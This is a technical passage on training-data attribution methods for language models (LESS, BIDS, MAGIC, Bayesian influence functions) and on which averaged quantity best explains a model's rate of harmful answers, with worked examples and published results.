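The maximum suits a developer who wants a model to do well on every subtask, because it keeps an example that helps greatly with one subtask even if it does nothing for the others. It is less suitable for explaining an average. If example a scores 0.3 on one subtask and −0.3 on another, while example b scores 0.2 on both, the maximum ranks a first, although a's average score is zero. No single vector can reproduce the maximum, so LESS needs a mean query gradient for every subtask.

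Taking a maximum also assumes that scores on different subtasks are comparable. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* tested this by using LESS to select data for seven benchmarks at once, with the same number of queries for each. The benchmarks ranged from coding to general knowledge, which made this a harder problem than the one Xia and colleagues had set. Although cosines cannot exceed 1, the typical size of the scores differed widely between benchmarks, and even between queries from the same benchmark.

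MMLU had the highest scores on average, so taking the maximum selected a disproportionate amount of data for it, but the extra data did not help. Llama-3-8B scored 64.7 on MMLU after training on the 10% of the data that LESS selected and 64.9 after training on a random 10%.

The study's alternative, BIDS, first puts the scores for each query on a common scale. It then selects examples one at a time. At each step, it subtracts the already selected examples' average score on each query from every candidate's score on that query, then picks the candidate with the largest remaining score on any query. Once the selection serves a query well, further examples for that query have little score remaining on it. The table gives the average over the seven benchmarks for Llama-3-8B.

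| Share of data selected | Random | LESS | BIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43.4 | 43.9 | 44.6 |
| 10% | 44.9 | 44.4 | 46.0 |
| 15% | 45.7 | 45.2 | 46.1 |

LESS did worse than random selection at the two larger sizes. BIDS beat random selection by only 0.4 to 1.2 points. After four epochs on the 15% of the data that BIDS selected, the model averaged 47.1, compared with 46.7 after four epochs on all the data and 46.9 after one.

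A developer who only wants to compare subtasks fairly could avoid the per-query scores that BIDS needs. She could score the training data with one mean gradient per subtask, then rescale each subtask's scores to the same average and spread before taking the maximum. This would not correct for differences between queries within a subtask.

Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, also kept the cosine for every pair of query and training example. They compared five ways of using these cosines to select 500 to 10,000 examples from Tulu V2, an instruction dataset. They used LESS gradients, Llama-2-7B and five target tasks.

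Going through the queries in turn and selecting the closest remaining example to each tended to work best for small selections. For larger ones, methods based on optimal transport did better. These treat selection as moving weight from the queries to nearby training examples, which spreads the selection over the queries. Ranking training examples by their highest cosine with any query often did badly, and gave the highest loss on three of the five tasks. One likely reason is that when a query has many close matches, they can fill most of the selection.

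This result is weaker evidence against LESS than it seems. Nayak and colleagues attribute the maximum rule to LESS, but they take the maximum over single queries, whereas LESS first averages within subtasks, which limits the effect of one unusual query. None of the five rules ranks examples by their mean score, so the comparison also does not show how well a mean query gradient would have done. The pattern did not hold consistently with a different training pool, and random selection often matched the more elaborate methods, especially for larger selections.

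In another experiment, the researchers sorted the training examples into ten groups by their distance from the queries, then trained a model on 500 examples from each group. The loss on the queries rose steadily with distance when they measured distance with LESS gradients, but not when they used the model's hidden states or a separate text encoder. But on four of the five tasks, the closest group according to the text encoder produced better benchmark scores than the closest group according to LESS, despite a much higher loss on the queries. Xia and colleagues had also found that lower loss did not always bring higher accuracy. LESS gradients predict the loss because they measure it, so a developer who cares about how often a model gives harmful answers has to check separately that this rate changes with the loss.

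## MAGIC: when each measured quantity needs its own pass back through training

LESS treats each training step as if no other steps came after it. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead follows the effect of an example's weight through the rest of the training run. On short runs, its scores predict the results of retraining far better than those of methods that use less compute. But each pass back through training handles only one measurement function, so averaging the query gradients saves more compute here than in any of the methods above.

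### Training as a function of the data weights

Ilyas and Engstrom fix the run's initial parameters and the order of its examples. The trained parameters, and therefore the measurement f, then depend only on the weights w₁, …, w_N that multiply the examples' losses. The influence score of example i is the slope of f with respect to wᵢ when every weight is 1, as in an ordinary run. This definition does not require training to have reached a minimum. Deleting an example changes its weight from 1 to 0, so the predicted change in f is minus the score, without the earlier factor of 1/N.

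With plain gradient descent, step t changes the parameters by

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η Σᵢ wᵢgᵢ(θₜ),

where the sum covers the examples in that step's batch. Let Δₜ be the gradient of the final measurement with respect to the parameters at step t. The backward pass starts at the last step T with Δ_T = q, the query gradient. It then visits the steps in reverse order and does two things at each one:

1. Add −ηΔₜ₊₁ᵀgᵢ(θₜ) to the score of every example in the batch.
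2. Compute Δₜ = Δₜ₊₁ − ηHₜΔₜ₊₁, where Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch's loss.

The first operation resembles the dot product in LESS, with Δ in place of q. The second accounts for how this step strengthens or undoes the effects of earlier ones. It needs only a Hessian-vector product, which software can compute without building the Hessian. With Adam, Δ also has entries for the optimizer's running averages.

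Suppose a model has one parameter that starts at 0, and η is 0.5. The first step trains on example a, with loss ½(θ − 4)², and the second on example b, with loss ½θ². The parameter moves to 2 and then back to 1. If f is the parameter itself, the backward pass starts with Δ₂ = 1. The gradient of b at 2 is 2, so b scores −1. The Hessian is 1, so Δ₁ = 0.5. The gradient of a at 0 is −4, so a scores 1. Without the second operation, a would score 2, because the calculation would not account for training on b undoing half of the step on a.

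Deleting a leaves the parameter at 0, and deleting b leaves it at 2, as the scores predict. Deleting both also leaves it at 0, but the scores predict 1. The scores are exact derivatives, but they don't account for interactions between the deleted examples.

### Recovering the intermediate states

The backward pass needs the parameters and optimizer averages from every training step. For a billion-parameter model trained with Adam, these take 12 GB per step in 32-bit numbers, so storing them for 10,000 steps would take 120 TB.

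MAGIC avoids this with REPLAY, an algorithm introduced in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). Because the run is deterministic, the developer can recover any state exactly by training again from an earlier checkpoint. REPLAY splits the run into segments, saves the state at the start of each one, and splits the segments again as the backward pass reaches them. If it splits them in two each time, a run of 10,000 steps requires holding about 27 states (320 GB) at once, but REPLAY has to run the training about 14 times.

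Quirke and colleagues added a scheme to Bergson that uses more storage and less computation. For the same run, it would save every 100th state, rerun the last 100 steps, pass back through them, and then repeat from the previous checkpoint. This stores about 200 states, or 2.4 TB, but runs each training step only twice. The states are much smaller if the developer trains only LoRA adapters.

### One pass for the average

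The query affects the backward pass only through the starting vector, and every later operation is linear in that vector. Starting the pass from the mean query gradient therefore gives the mean of the scores. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, point out that one pass can measure any linear combination of queries this way.

EK-FAC can use the same training gradients for every query, but MAGIC has to multiply each query's own vector by the Hessian at every training step. A developer could carry several vectors back through training together and share the recomputed states, but she would still need separate Hessian products for each query.

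According to Bergson's documentation, MAGIC uses as much compute as 3 to 5 training runs, compared with about 1 to 2 for EK-FAC. The table applies these figures to 100 prompts, assuming a large training set and enough memory for EK-FAC to process the queries together.

| Target | EK-FAC, in training runs | MAGIC, in training runs |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 1–2 | 3–5 |
| 100 prompts, scored separately | slightly more than 1–2 | 300–500 |
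| Average over 100 prompts | 1–2 | 3–5 |

If one fine-tuning run takes 10 GPU-hours, attributing the average with MAGIC takes 30 to 50 GPU-hours, and scoring the 100 prompts separately takes 3,000 to 5,000. With that much compute, the developer could retrain the model several hundred times on different subsets of the data and measure all 100 prompts each time.

The ratio between the two methods' running times depends on the setting. For a single test image and a small classifier, Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC took 15 minutes, while EK-FAC and TRAK took 20 to 100 times as long.

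A contrast between two sets of prompts, like the one in IF-Guide, still needs only one pass. Scoring 10 topics separately takes 10 passes, as does trying 10 different weightings of the prompts. The command in Bergson's *MAGIC Attribution* accepts a set of queries and starts from the gradient of their evaluation loss.

Chen and colleagues tried to recover each query's scores from fewer passes by measuring well-chosen combinations of queries and estimating the individual scores from them. On a 92-million-parameter language model with 500 queries, using one pass per query gave scores whose correlation with retraining averaged 0.995. Their best method reached 0.39 with 50 passes and 0.55 with 100. The mean over queries needs only one pass, with no need to estimate individual scores.

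Their method also uses a forward pass, which computes how the final parameters would respond to a change in the data weights. This could help a developer who has only the mean scores. Once she has chosen a group of training examples to remove, one forward pass predicts the change in the parameters. The dot product of this change with each prompt's query gradient then predicts the effect on that prompt.

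She should also check whether a few prompts dominate the mean. When the same experiment was extended to 600 queries, the quarter of queries with the largest scores accounted for 77% of the sum of all squared scores. The size of a query's scores had a rank correlation of 0.996 with the length of its gradient, so she can check for dominant prompts by comparing gradient lengths before starting the backward pass.

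### How well the scores predict retraining

Bergson's documentation reports correlations above 0.9 between MAGIC's scores and the effects of retraining "in well-behaved settings", compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.5 for methods that need less compute. The tests behind these figures are similar to the linear datamodeling score, but they often remove only 1% of the data instead of half. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) also tests MAGIC on small language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. The table gives the main results.

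| Source | Training run | Queries | MAGIC | Cheaper methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 images | 50 images | 0.96 | 0.25 at best |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, LoRA instruction tuning | 32 MMLU questions | 0.97 | near chance |
| Quirke and colleagues | GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text | 50 passages | 0.98 | 0.18–0.39 |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 images | 500 images | 0.91 | not tested |
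| Lee and colleagues | 152M parameters, four windows of 100 steps | 8 problems | 0.86–0.99 | 0.13–0.21 in two windows |
| Lee and colleagues | 86M parameters, full run of 30,518 steps | held-out problems | 0.17–0.22 | not tested |

The 0.39 for GPT-2 is from SOURCE, which approximates the backward pass using a few checkpoints. Bergson's *SOURCE (Approximate Unrolling)* compares this method to averaging an influence function over those checkpoints.

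The gap between MAGIC and methods that need less compute is partly due to how the tests are designed. Ilyas and Engstrom retrain with the same initial parameters and data order, so that only the data changes. Methods such as TRAK are designed to predict the average result over many random runs, so anything peculiar to the one run counts as error in this test.

A developer who retrains with a new random seed may not be able to rely on the old scores. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimizer, the rank correlation between the old and new scores for individual blocks of training text was at most 0.09. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging the predictions over several seeds, but each additional seed takes as much compute as another 3 to 5 training runs.

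The full run in the last row failed because Δ grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, that growth multiplies Δ by more than 10⁵². The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3 × 10³⁸, so almost 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the size of Δ removed the overflow, but the scores still barely predicted the results of retraining. Averaging queries cannot fix this, because the mean query gradient passes back through the same steps.

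Shorter runs worked better. With 256 sequences per step, the correlation for the 86-million-parameter model was 0.57 to 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. But Chen and colleagues' ResNet-9 run lasted 2,000 steps, so the number of steps is not the only factor. Training also has to be smooth, so that a small change in the data weights changes the gradient only slightly. Larger batches help, as does starting the attribution after the first few hundred steps. Ilyas and Engstrom also add a small constant inside the square root in Adam's update. Larger constants stopped Lee and colleagues' models from learning arithmetic.

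### Averages and generated behavior

Each correlation in the table is an average of correlations computed for single queries. The scaling errors that spoiled the mean in the TRAK example are less of a concern for MAGIC, because its predictions matched the actual losses in absolute size when Ilyas and Engstrom plotted them for individual examples.

Quirke and colleagues tested MAGIC on an averaged target, a model's average loss on a set of multiple-choice biosecurity questions. They took a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology from its pretraining data, fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly of text related to such knowledge, and used MAGIC to attribute the loss to individual tokens. Retraining without the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. This is strong evidence that the scores found influential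 tokens, but they did not run EK-FAC on the same task, so the test does not show how much MAGIC's extra compute improved the attribution.

Engstrom and colleagues used the average loss on a set of target examples to choose instruction-tuning data for Gemma-2B. They repeatedly computed the gradient of this loss with respect to the data weights, adjusted the selection and retrained. Accuracy on MMLU was 42.5%, against 41.8% for LESS and 41.2% for training on all the data. On BBH, it was 36.7%, against 35.2% for both alternatives. The average loss was therefore a useful target, although the gains were small.

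None of these experiments tested whether MAGIC can predict a behavior rate. Lee and colleagues came closest by measuring both the loss on correct answers and the number of problems the model solved. In the first window for the 152-million-parameter model, before it could solve any of the 200 test problems, MAGIC predicted changes in the loss with a correlation of 0.99. But across all the windows they checked, the number of solved problems rose by at most seven, and the main improvement came later. Accurate predictions of the loss were therefore a poor guide to how often the model would answer correctly.

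Removing a whole type of data had a much larger effect. When the researchers deleted all the worked arithmetic examples and trained for eight epochs, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 after they deleted the same amount of random data. Yet adding up the worked examples' scores from the 100-step windows would have predicted little change, because strongly helpful and strongly harmful blocks nearly canceled, leaving an average near zero. The deletion experiment lasted much longer than the windows, so it does not contradict the tests on small random removals, but it is closer to what a developer would do to remove a behavior.

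### Bayesian influence functions

Averaging saves almost nothing in the method of Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. They start from the trained model and take many noisy training steps, with a pull back toward the original parameters. At each sampled set of parameters, or draw, they record the loss on every training example and the measurement for every query. The influence score is

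score of z = −Cov(L(z, θ), f(θ)),

where the covariance runs over the draws. If a harmful answer tends to be more likely when the loss on z is lower, the covariance is negative and the score is positive.

Covariance is linear in f, so the score for the mean measurement is again the mean of the per-prompt scores. But the developer still has to run the model on every prompt at every draw to compute the mean measurement. With 2,000 draws, 10,000 training examples and 100 prompts, she needs 20.2 million forward passes whether she averages or not. Averaging only reduces the stored query measurements from 200,000 to 2,000 and the number of covariances by a factor of 100.

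Kreer and colleagues also use correlations instead of covariances, so that examples with highly variable losses do not dominate. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) does the same for language models because the results are more stable. The averaging identity no longer holds after dividing by each query's standard deviation, as with cosines in LESS. If the developer keeps the separate measurements, she can decide later whether to average before or after this division.

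On CIFAR-10, these scores predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC, but they did worse when Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a very small language model. The researchers attribute the worse predictions to the difficulty of sampling parameters for language models.

The method is fast when scoring few training examples. For 400 training sequences and 18 queries, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest Pythia models tested. It would be a poor choice for searching 5 million training examples. A forward pass takes about a third as much compute as a gradient, so 2,000 draws would take roughly 670 times as much compute as the training gradients that EK-FAC needs.

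## Averaging log-probabilities, log-odds or probabilities over the same prompts

The methods above can attribute any smooth measurement, so the developer has to choose which number to average over her prompts. IF-Guide averages log-probabilities. TRAK averages log-odds, which let it treat the network as a logistic regression. But a developer who counts harmful answers wants to explain the behavior rate, which is an average of probabilities.

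For a single prompt, the same training examples rank highest whether the query uses the gradient of the probability, the log-probability or the log-odds. Log-probability and log-odds both increase with probability, so the three gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. In an average over several prompts, these lengths determine how much each prompt counts.

### How much each prompt counts

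Suppose a model answers four harmful requests with a single word, "yes" to comply or "no" to refuse. It complies with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001, so the behavior rate is 37.5%. For a prompt with probability p, the log-odds are f = log(p/(1 − p)). Solving for p gives 1/(1 + e^(−f)), whose slope with respect to f is p(1 − p). The slope of log p is this number divided by p, or 1 − p. By the chain rule,

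∇ log p = (1 − p)∇f and ∇p = p(1 − p)∇f.

If ∇f has about the same length for every prompt, the factors in front of it determine each prompt's share of the mean query gradient.

| Probability of complying | Share with log-probability (1 − p) | Share with log-odds (1) | Share with probability (p(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4% | 25% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 25% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 25% | 21% |
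| 0.001 | 40% | 25% | 0.2% |

These differences can reverse a ranking. Suppose extra weight on training example a raises the log-odds of complying by 2 on the 0.001 prompt only, and extra weight on example b raises them by 1 on the 0.5 prompt only. With mean log-probability as the measurement, a scores 0.5, which is four times b's score of 0.125. With mean probability, b scores 0.0625, which is 125 times a's score of 0.0005.

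### What each average measures

The mean log-probability is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is 8.2% here. Doubling the model's probability of complying with the rarest request, from 0.001 to 0.002, raises the mean log-probability as much as doubling it for the second request, from 0.5 to 1. If users send 1,000 copies of each request, the first change adds one harmful answer and the second change adds 500. The mean log-probability therefore suits a developer who cares about proportional changes, perhaps because she wants an early warning about prompts on which the behavior is still rare.

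With log-probabilities, it also matters whether she measures complying or refusing. The gradient of the log-probability of refusing is −p∇f, which gives the four prompts shares of 60%, 33%, 7% and 0.07%. The data that most raise the log-probability of complying are not necessarily the data that most lower the log-probability of refusing. With log-odds or probabilities, switching from complying to refusing only reverses the sign of every score. When there are only two possible answers, the log-odds equal the log-probability of complying minus that of refusing.

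The mean probability is the behavior rate, so only its gradient correctly predicts small changes in the rate. For large changes, the prediction can fail badly on rare behaviors. If new training data raised the log-odds on the 0.001 prompt by 7, the probability of complying would rise to 0.52, but the derivative predicts less than 0.01. For a behavior with two possible answers, the developer can do better by predicting the change in log-odds for each prompt, converting the results to probabilities and averaging them. The conversion is nonlinear, so she needs a separate prediction for every prompt. The forward pass that Chen and colleagues describe can supply these for one chosen group of training examples.

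### From one-word answers to long completions

Most behaviors involve more than one word, and the probability of any exact long answer is tiny. If a harmful answer has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1, its probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Averaging the probabilities of such answers is useless because the gradient would reflect only the likeliest ones. The gradient of a string's probability is the probability times the gradient of its log-probability, so an answer with a log-probability of −90 would get 22,000 times the weight of one with −100. Averaging the log-odds of whole answers gives almost the same gradient as averaging their log-probabilities, since 1 − p is almost exactly 1.

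The model can give harmful answers half of the time even if each one is very unlikely, because the behavior is spread over a vast number of strings. Suppose a model writes harmful answer A with probability 0.2, harmful answer B with probability 0.2 and a refusal with probability 0.6. A training example that shifts a little probability from B to A raises the log-probability of A but leaves the behavior rate at 0.4. A developer who measured only A would give this example a positive score.

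She also has to decide how to combine the tokens of an answer. Summing their log-probabilities gives the log-probability of the whole answer, while averaging them, as in LESS, gives short answers more weight. If the token gradients were orthogonal and equally long, summing would make the gradient of a 200-token answer about 3.2 times as long as that of a 20-token answer, and averaging would make it about 0.32 times as long.

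The factor 1 − p also applies to single tokens. A token that the model predicts with probability 0.99 has a weight of 0.01 in the sum of log-probabilities, so predictable tokens contribute little. In TRAK's sum of token log-odds, every token has a weight of 1, however predictable it is.

### Estimating the rate's gradient from samples

The developer cannot add up the probabilities of all harmful answers, but she can estimate the gradient of their sum. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model writes completion y for prompt x, and let r(y) be 1 if y shows the behavior and 0 otherwise. The probability of the behavior on this prompt is

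p(x) = Σ_y π(y | x) r(y).

Only π depends on the parameters. Since ∇π = π∇ log π, the gradient is

∇p(x) = Σ_y π(y | x) r(y) ∇ log π(y | x) = E[r(y) ∇ log π(y | x)],

where the expectation runs over completions sampled from the model. This is the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, which dates from 1992. The developer samples completions, has a classifier or a person judge them, multiplies each log-probability gradient by its outcome and averages the results. The judge does not need a gradient. The outcome can also be a graded score, in which case the estimate is for the gradient of the mean score.

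The estimator is noisy because most of a long completion's log-probability gradient has to do with its wording, not with the behavior. Subtracting a constant b, called a baseline, from every outcome can reduce the noise. It does not change the expected value, because the probabilities of all completions always add up to 1:

E[b ∇ log π] = b Σ_y ∇π(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0.

To see how much the baseline helps, suppose the gradient has variance σ² in some direction, whether or not a completion shows the behavior, and that its mean in that direction is negligible. The variance of one sample's contribution is then about

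σ² E[(r − b)²] = σ² [p(1 − p) + (p − b)²].

The best baseline is the probability p itself. It reduces the variance from σ²p to σ²p(1 − p), a cut of 90% when p is 0.9, 50% when p is 0.5 and only 0.1% when p is 0.001. Even the best baseline therefore barely reduces noise for rare behaviors, and a poor one can add noise. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) uses the estimator to trace a robot's success rate to its training data, counting a success as 1 and a failure as −1. Apart from a factor of two, this is the same as using a baseline of ½, which by the formula above reduces noise only if the success rate exceeds 25%.

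The formula does not hold for the one-word answers, because the length of the gradient depends strongly on the outcome. Subtracting p can then make the estimate noisier. But the developer does not need to sample these answers, because they can read the probability directly from the model.

In practice, she does not know p, so she uses the share of her n samples that show the behavior. Each sample then affects its own baseline, which shrinks the expected gradient by a factor of 1 − 1/n. This is harmless if every prompt has the same number of samples. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the mean judge score of each question's 10 completions, so the expected gradient shrinks by 10% for every question.

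### Pooling the completions that show the behavior

Without a baseline, completions that do not show the behavior contribute nothing to the estimate. The developer can therefore sample the same number of completions for every prompt, keep only those that show the behavior, put them all in one pool and average their log-probability gradients. In expectation, the sum over the pool is

n Σ_x ∇p(x),

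where n is the number of samples per prompt. This points in the direction of the behavior rate's gradient. Dividing by the size of the pool gives the average, which has a different length but ranks the training examples in the same order. With many samples, the result approaches the gradient of the logarithm of the behavior rate.

She can therefore use an ordinary mean of log-probabilities and still attribute the rate, as long as the completions are on-policy and the number from each prompt is proportional to how often that prompt elicits the behavior. Suppose the four requests now call for long answers, and she samples 1,000 for each. She should get about 900, 500, 100 and 1 harmful answers. The average log-probability gradient of the harmful answers to one prompt is ∇ log p(x), or (1 − p)∇f. Multiplying each prompt's 1 − p by its number of harmful answers gives 90, 250, 90 and 1, which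 are the weights p(1 − p) times 1,000.

In the earlier example with answers A and B, the pool would contain equal numbers of each. A training example that shifts probability from B to A would raise A's log-probability and lower B's by the same amount to first order, so its score would correctly be zero.

Reinforcement learning research has examined other ways to combine the samples, because training a model to answer correctly requires the same gradient. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that several popular algorithms maximize different functions of the probability of a correct answer. GRPO, for example, divides each prompt's centered outcomes by their standard deviation, which corresponds roughly to averaging the arcsine of the square root of each probability. The table applies these rules to the four prompts. The third row gives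 the expected result for exactly 10 samples per prompt, and the other rows assume enough samples for accurate estimates.

| How the developer combines the samples | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.001 | What she averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all completions that show the behavior | 21% | 58% | 21% | 0.2% | probability |
| Use equally many such completions per prompt | 4% | 20% | 36% | 40% | log-probability |
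| Average such completions within each prompt, from 10 samples | 8% | 42% | 49% | 0.8% | a mixture of the two |
| Subtract each prompt's rate, divide by the standard deviation | 27% | 44% | 27% | 3% | arcsine of the square root |
| Subtract each prompt's rate, divide by the variance | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | log-odds |

The second row shows why equal quotas change the target. If the developer samples until she has 20 harmful answers to every prompt, the 0.001 prompt contributes as many answers as the 0.9 prompt, and the result is the mean of ∇ log p(x), not the gradient of the rate. She would also need about 20,000 samples for the 0.001 prompt.

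Giving every prompt the same number of samples and averaging within each prompt leads to yet another target. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that with N samples, this average has an expected value of

[1 − (1 − p)^N] ∇ log p.

The factor in brackets is the chance of getting at least one completion that shows the behavior. With 10 samples, it is 1% for the 0.001 prompt, so that prompt's share falls from 40% to 0.8%. Taking more samples would reduce the noise, but it would also change what she is measuring. *SERA* (2026) makes the same point about a version with a baseline and proposes giving more samples to prompts with lower success rates. That makes sense for someone who wants the mean log-probability, but pooling successes from unequal numbers of samples per prompt would no longer give the rate.

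### Borrowed text and length normalization

The pooling result does not hold for borrowed completions because the model would not write them as often as they appear in the query set. In principle, the developer can correct for this by weighting each completion by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the original source, but these weights vary wildly for long texts. If the log-probabilities under the two sources differ by an average of 0.1 per token, the weight of a 100-token completion changes by a factor of 22,000.

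With borrowed text, a baseline is also no longer guaranteed to leave the target unchanged. The expected log-probability gradient is zero over completions sampled from the model, but over someone else's text it points toward writing more like that source, in subject and style as well as behavior. This helps explain why a plain mean over borrowed toxic completions favored ordinary prose in IF-Guide.

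The remedy in IF-Guide, subtracting the mean gradient of non-toxic completions, has a different effect on on-policy samples. Let A be the mean gradient of the completions that show the behavior, B the mean of the rest, and P the share that show it. The mean over all samples is PA + (1 − P)B, and subtracting it from A leaves

A − [PA + (1 − P)B] = (1 − P)(A − B).

When the samples are on-policy and each prompt has the same number of them, the contrast A − B therefore differs only in length from the score-function estimate with P as the baseline. In this case the subtraction reduces noise without changing the direction the estimate converges to as the number of samples grows, but with borrowed completions it does change that direction.

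A separate baseline for each prompt removes more noise than one shared baseline when the prompts have very different rates. By the variance formula above, a shared baseline would reduce the variance by 38% for the four prompts, and separate baselines would reduce it by 71%.

Coalson and colleagues used completions from another source for IF-Guide, partly because the model's own toxic completions were too similar to one another. That similarity is acceptable to a developer who wants to explain the rate, because if most of the model's toxic output takes one form, most of the gradient should come from that form. But it makes the result a poor guide to toxicity that other prompts might elicit.

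Length normalization causes a less obvious problem. If the developer divides each completion's log-probability by its length T, the expected gradient becomes

E[(r/T) ∇ log π] = ∇E[r/T].

She is then measuring the average of r/T, in which short harmful answers count more than long ones. Suppose half of the answers are harmful and have 200 tokens each. A training example that cut them to 100 tokens would double this average without changing the number of harmful answers. Subtracting a baseline also changes the expectation, because the mean of (∇ log π)/T is the gradient of the mean of 1/T, which is usually not zero. To attribute the rate, she should sum the token log-probabilities.

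Sampling settings can have a similar effect. Many developers sample at a low temperature, which makes likely tokens more likely, or exclude unlikely tokens. The pooling result then holds only for log-probabilities under the adjusted distribution, but attribution libraries normally compute the unadjusted ones.

### Rare behaviors and large changes

The strongest reason to use log-probabilities of fixed completions is that they give a signal even when the model almost never shows the behavior. If a developer samples 1,000 answers to the prompt with a 0.001 probability of a harmful answer, there is a 37% chance that none is harmful. Without a baseline, the score-function estimate is then exactly zero. Subtracting the sample mean leaves it at zero, because that mean is zero too. If she writes a harmful answer herself, the gradient of its log-probability is useful however unlikely the model is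 to produce that answer.

The choice of average can greatly affect training. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* trained an image classifier on ImageNet with a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Maximizing the mean probability of a correct guess produced no meaningful improvement from a low starting accuracy, even with many samples per image. Maximizing the mean log-probability worked, and a version that averages only successful samples did nearly as well when given enough samples.

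Log-probabilities of fixed text also have no sampling noise, so two runs give the same scores, though different text would give different scores. They match the training loss too. Most of the evidence that influence scores predict the results of retraining, including MAGIC's correlations above 0.9, concerns losses or log-odds on fixed text. Scores based on judged samples have been tested much less.

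Neither log-probabilities nor probabilities give much signal about a behavior that the model almost always shows. When p is 0.999, both weights are about 0.001. To find the data behind such a behavior, a developer can use log-odds or the log-probability of a refusal. Experiments on factual recall fit this pattern. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) took single extra training steps on the sentences that their method, TrackStar, ranked highest. This raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 0.69 percentage points for facts the model already predicted correctly and 1.42 points for the others.

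The argument for using the rate is that the developer wants to change it. The rate includes every wording the model uses and gives little weight to prompts on which a small change could hardly matter. She can also use the same judge for attribution and evaluation. Predicting the loss on fixed answers well does not guarantee predicting behavior well, as Lee and colleagues found when their models' losses changed well before the models could solve arithmetic problems. But the rate would not have helped there, because its gradient is also close to zero when a model solves nothing.

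Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other function of the probability to the probability itself. They point out that a sufficiently flexible model would learn to always answer correctly whichever function it optimized. That argument applies poorly to attribution, which depends on gradients at the trained parameters rather than on where unlimited training would end. Davis and Recht also acknowledge that the best choice depends on the task when there are several questions.

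Another result in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* suggests that the better average depends on the length of training. On a fixed set of grade-school math problems, training on the mean success rate reached its highest accuracy after about 10 epochs. Training on an approximation to mean log-probability improved accuracy more slowly, but overtook it after about 30 epochs and reached a higher peak. Influence scores estimate the effect of small changes, for which the rate's gradient should be more accurate. Removing much of the training data is closer to the longer training run, where prompts that hardly matter now can become important.

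Pooling the completions is therefore a sensible default if sampling yields several hundred that show the behavior. If it yields almost none, she has to use written or borrowed completions, and she should describe the result as attributing those texts' log-probabilities, not the behavior rate.

### Published comparisons

Chang and colleagues ran the most direct test of different measurement functions for a large language model. Using an 8-billion-parameter model, they searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for the most influential ones for 5,415 factual prompts. They compared gradients of the loss, the log-odds and the logit, which is the raw score the model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. The table reports two measures of how well each version found sentences that state the fact: the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if such a sentence always comes first, and the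 share of facts with such a sentence in the top 10. The last column gives the average rise in the answer's probability after one training step on a top-ranked sentence.

| Gradient | Mean reciprocal rank | Share with a supporting sentence in the top 10 | Rise in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.295 | 40.6% | 0.87 |
| Log-odds | 0.293 | 40.3% | 0.87 |
| Logit | 0.288 | 38.8% | 0.71 |

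The near tie between loss and log-odds is weak evidence about which quantity to attribute. Before comparing gradients, Chang and colleagues multiplied each token's gradient by the slope of the loss with respect to the chosen function. For log-odds, that slope is −(1 − p), and by the chain rule the product is the loss gradient again. The two versions should therefore differ only through details such as rounding or the order of corrections. The logit version does differ from the loss, because it leaves out changes in the scores of competing tokens, and it did somewhat worse.

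Applying the factor 1 − p once per example, using the average probability of its tokens as TRAK does, made a larger difference. When this was the only change, the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.122 to 0.001. Averaging the factor lets predictable tokens count as much as surprising ones, which could explain the drop. But the change affected the training gradients as well as the query gradients, so the test does not show how much of the drop came from measuring log-odds on the queries.

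Earlier work compared measurement functions by how well a linear model could predict them. *Datamodels* (2022) trains many image classifiers on random subsets of the data and fits their outputs as a sum of contributions from the training examples. It uses the margin between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes, rather than correctness, because a 0 or 1 discards the classifier's confidence and is poorly suited to least-squares fitting. These are good reasons to prefer a margin when predicting single classifications, but averaging correctness over hundreds of prompts or samples gives a much smoother number.

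*Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) tests attribution of both the training loss and the log-probability of generated images. The log-probability tests used models trained on a version of the dataset with noise added to the pixel values, so the results do not isolate the effect of changing which quantity is measured. In the loss tests, influence scores predicted far too often that removing data would lower the loss on a generated image.

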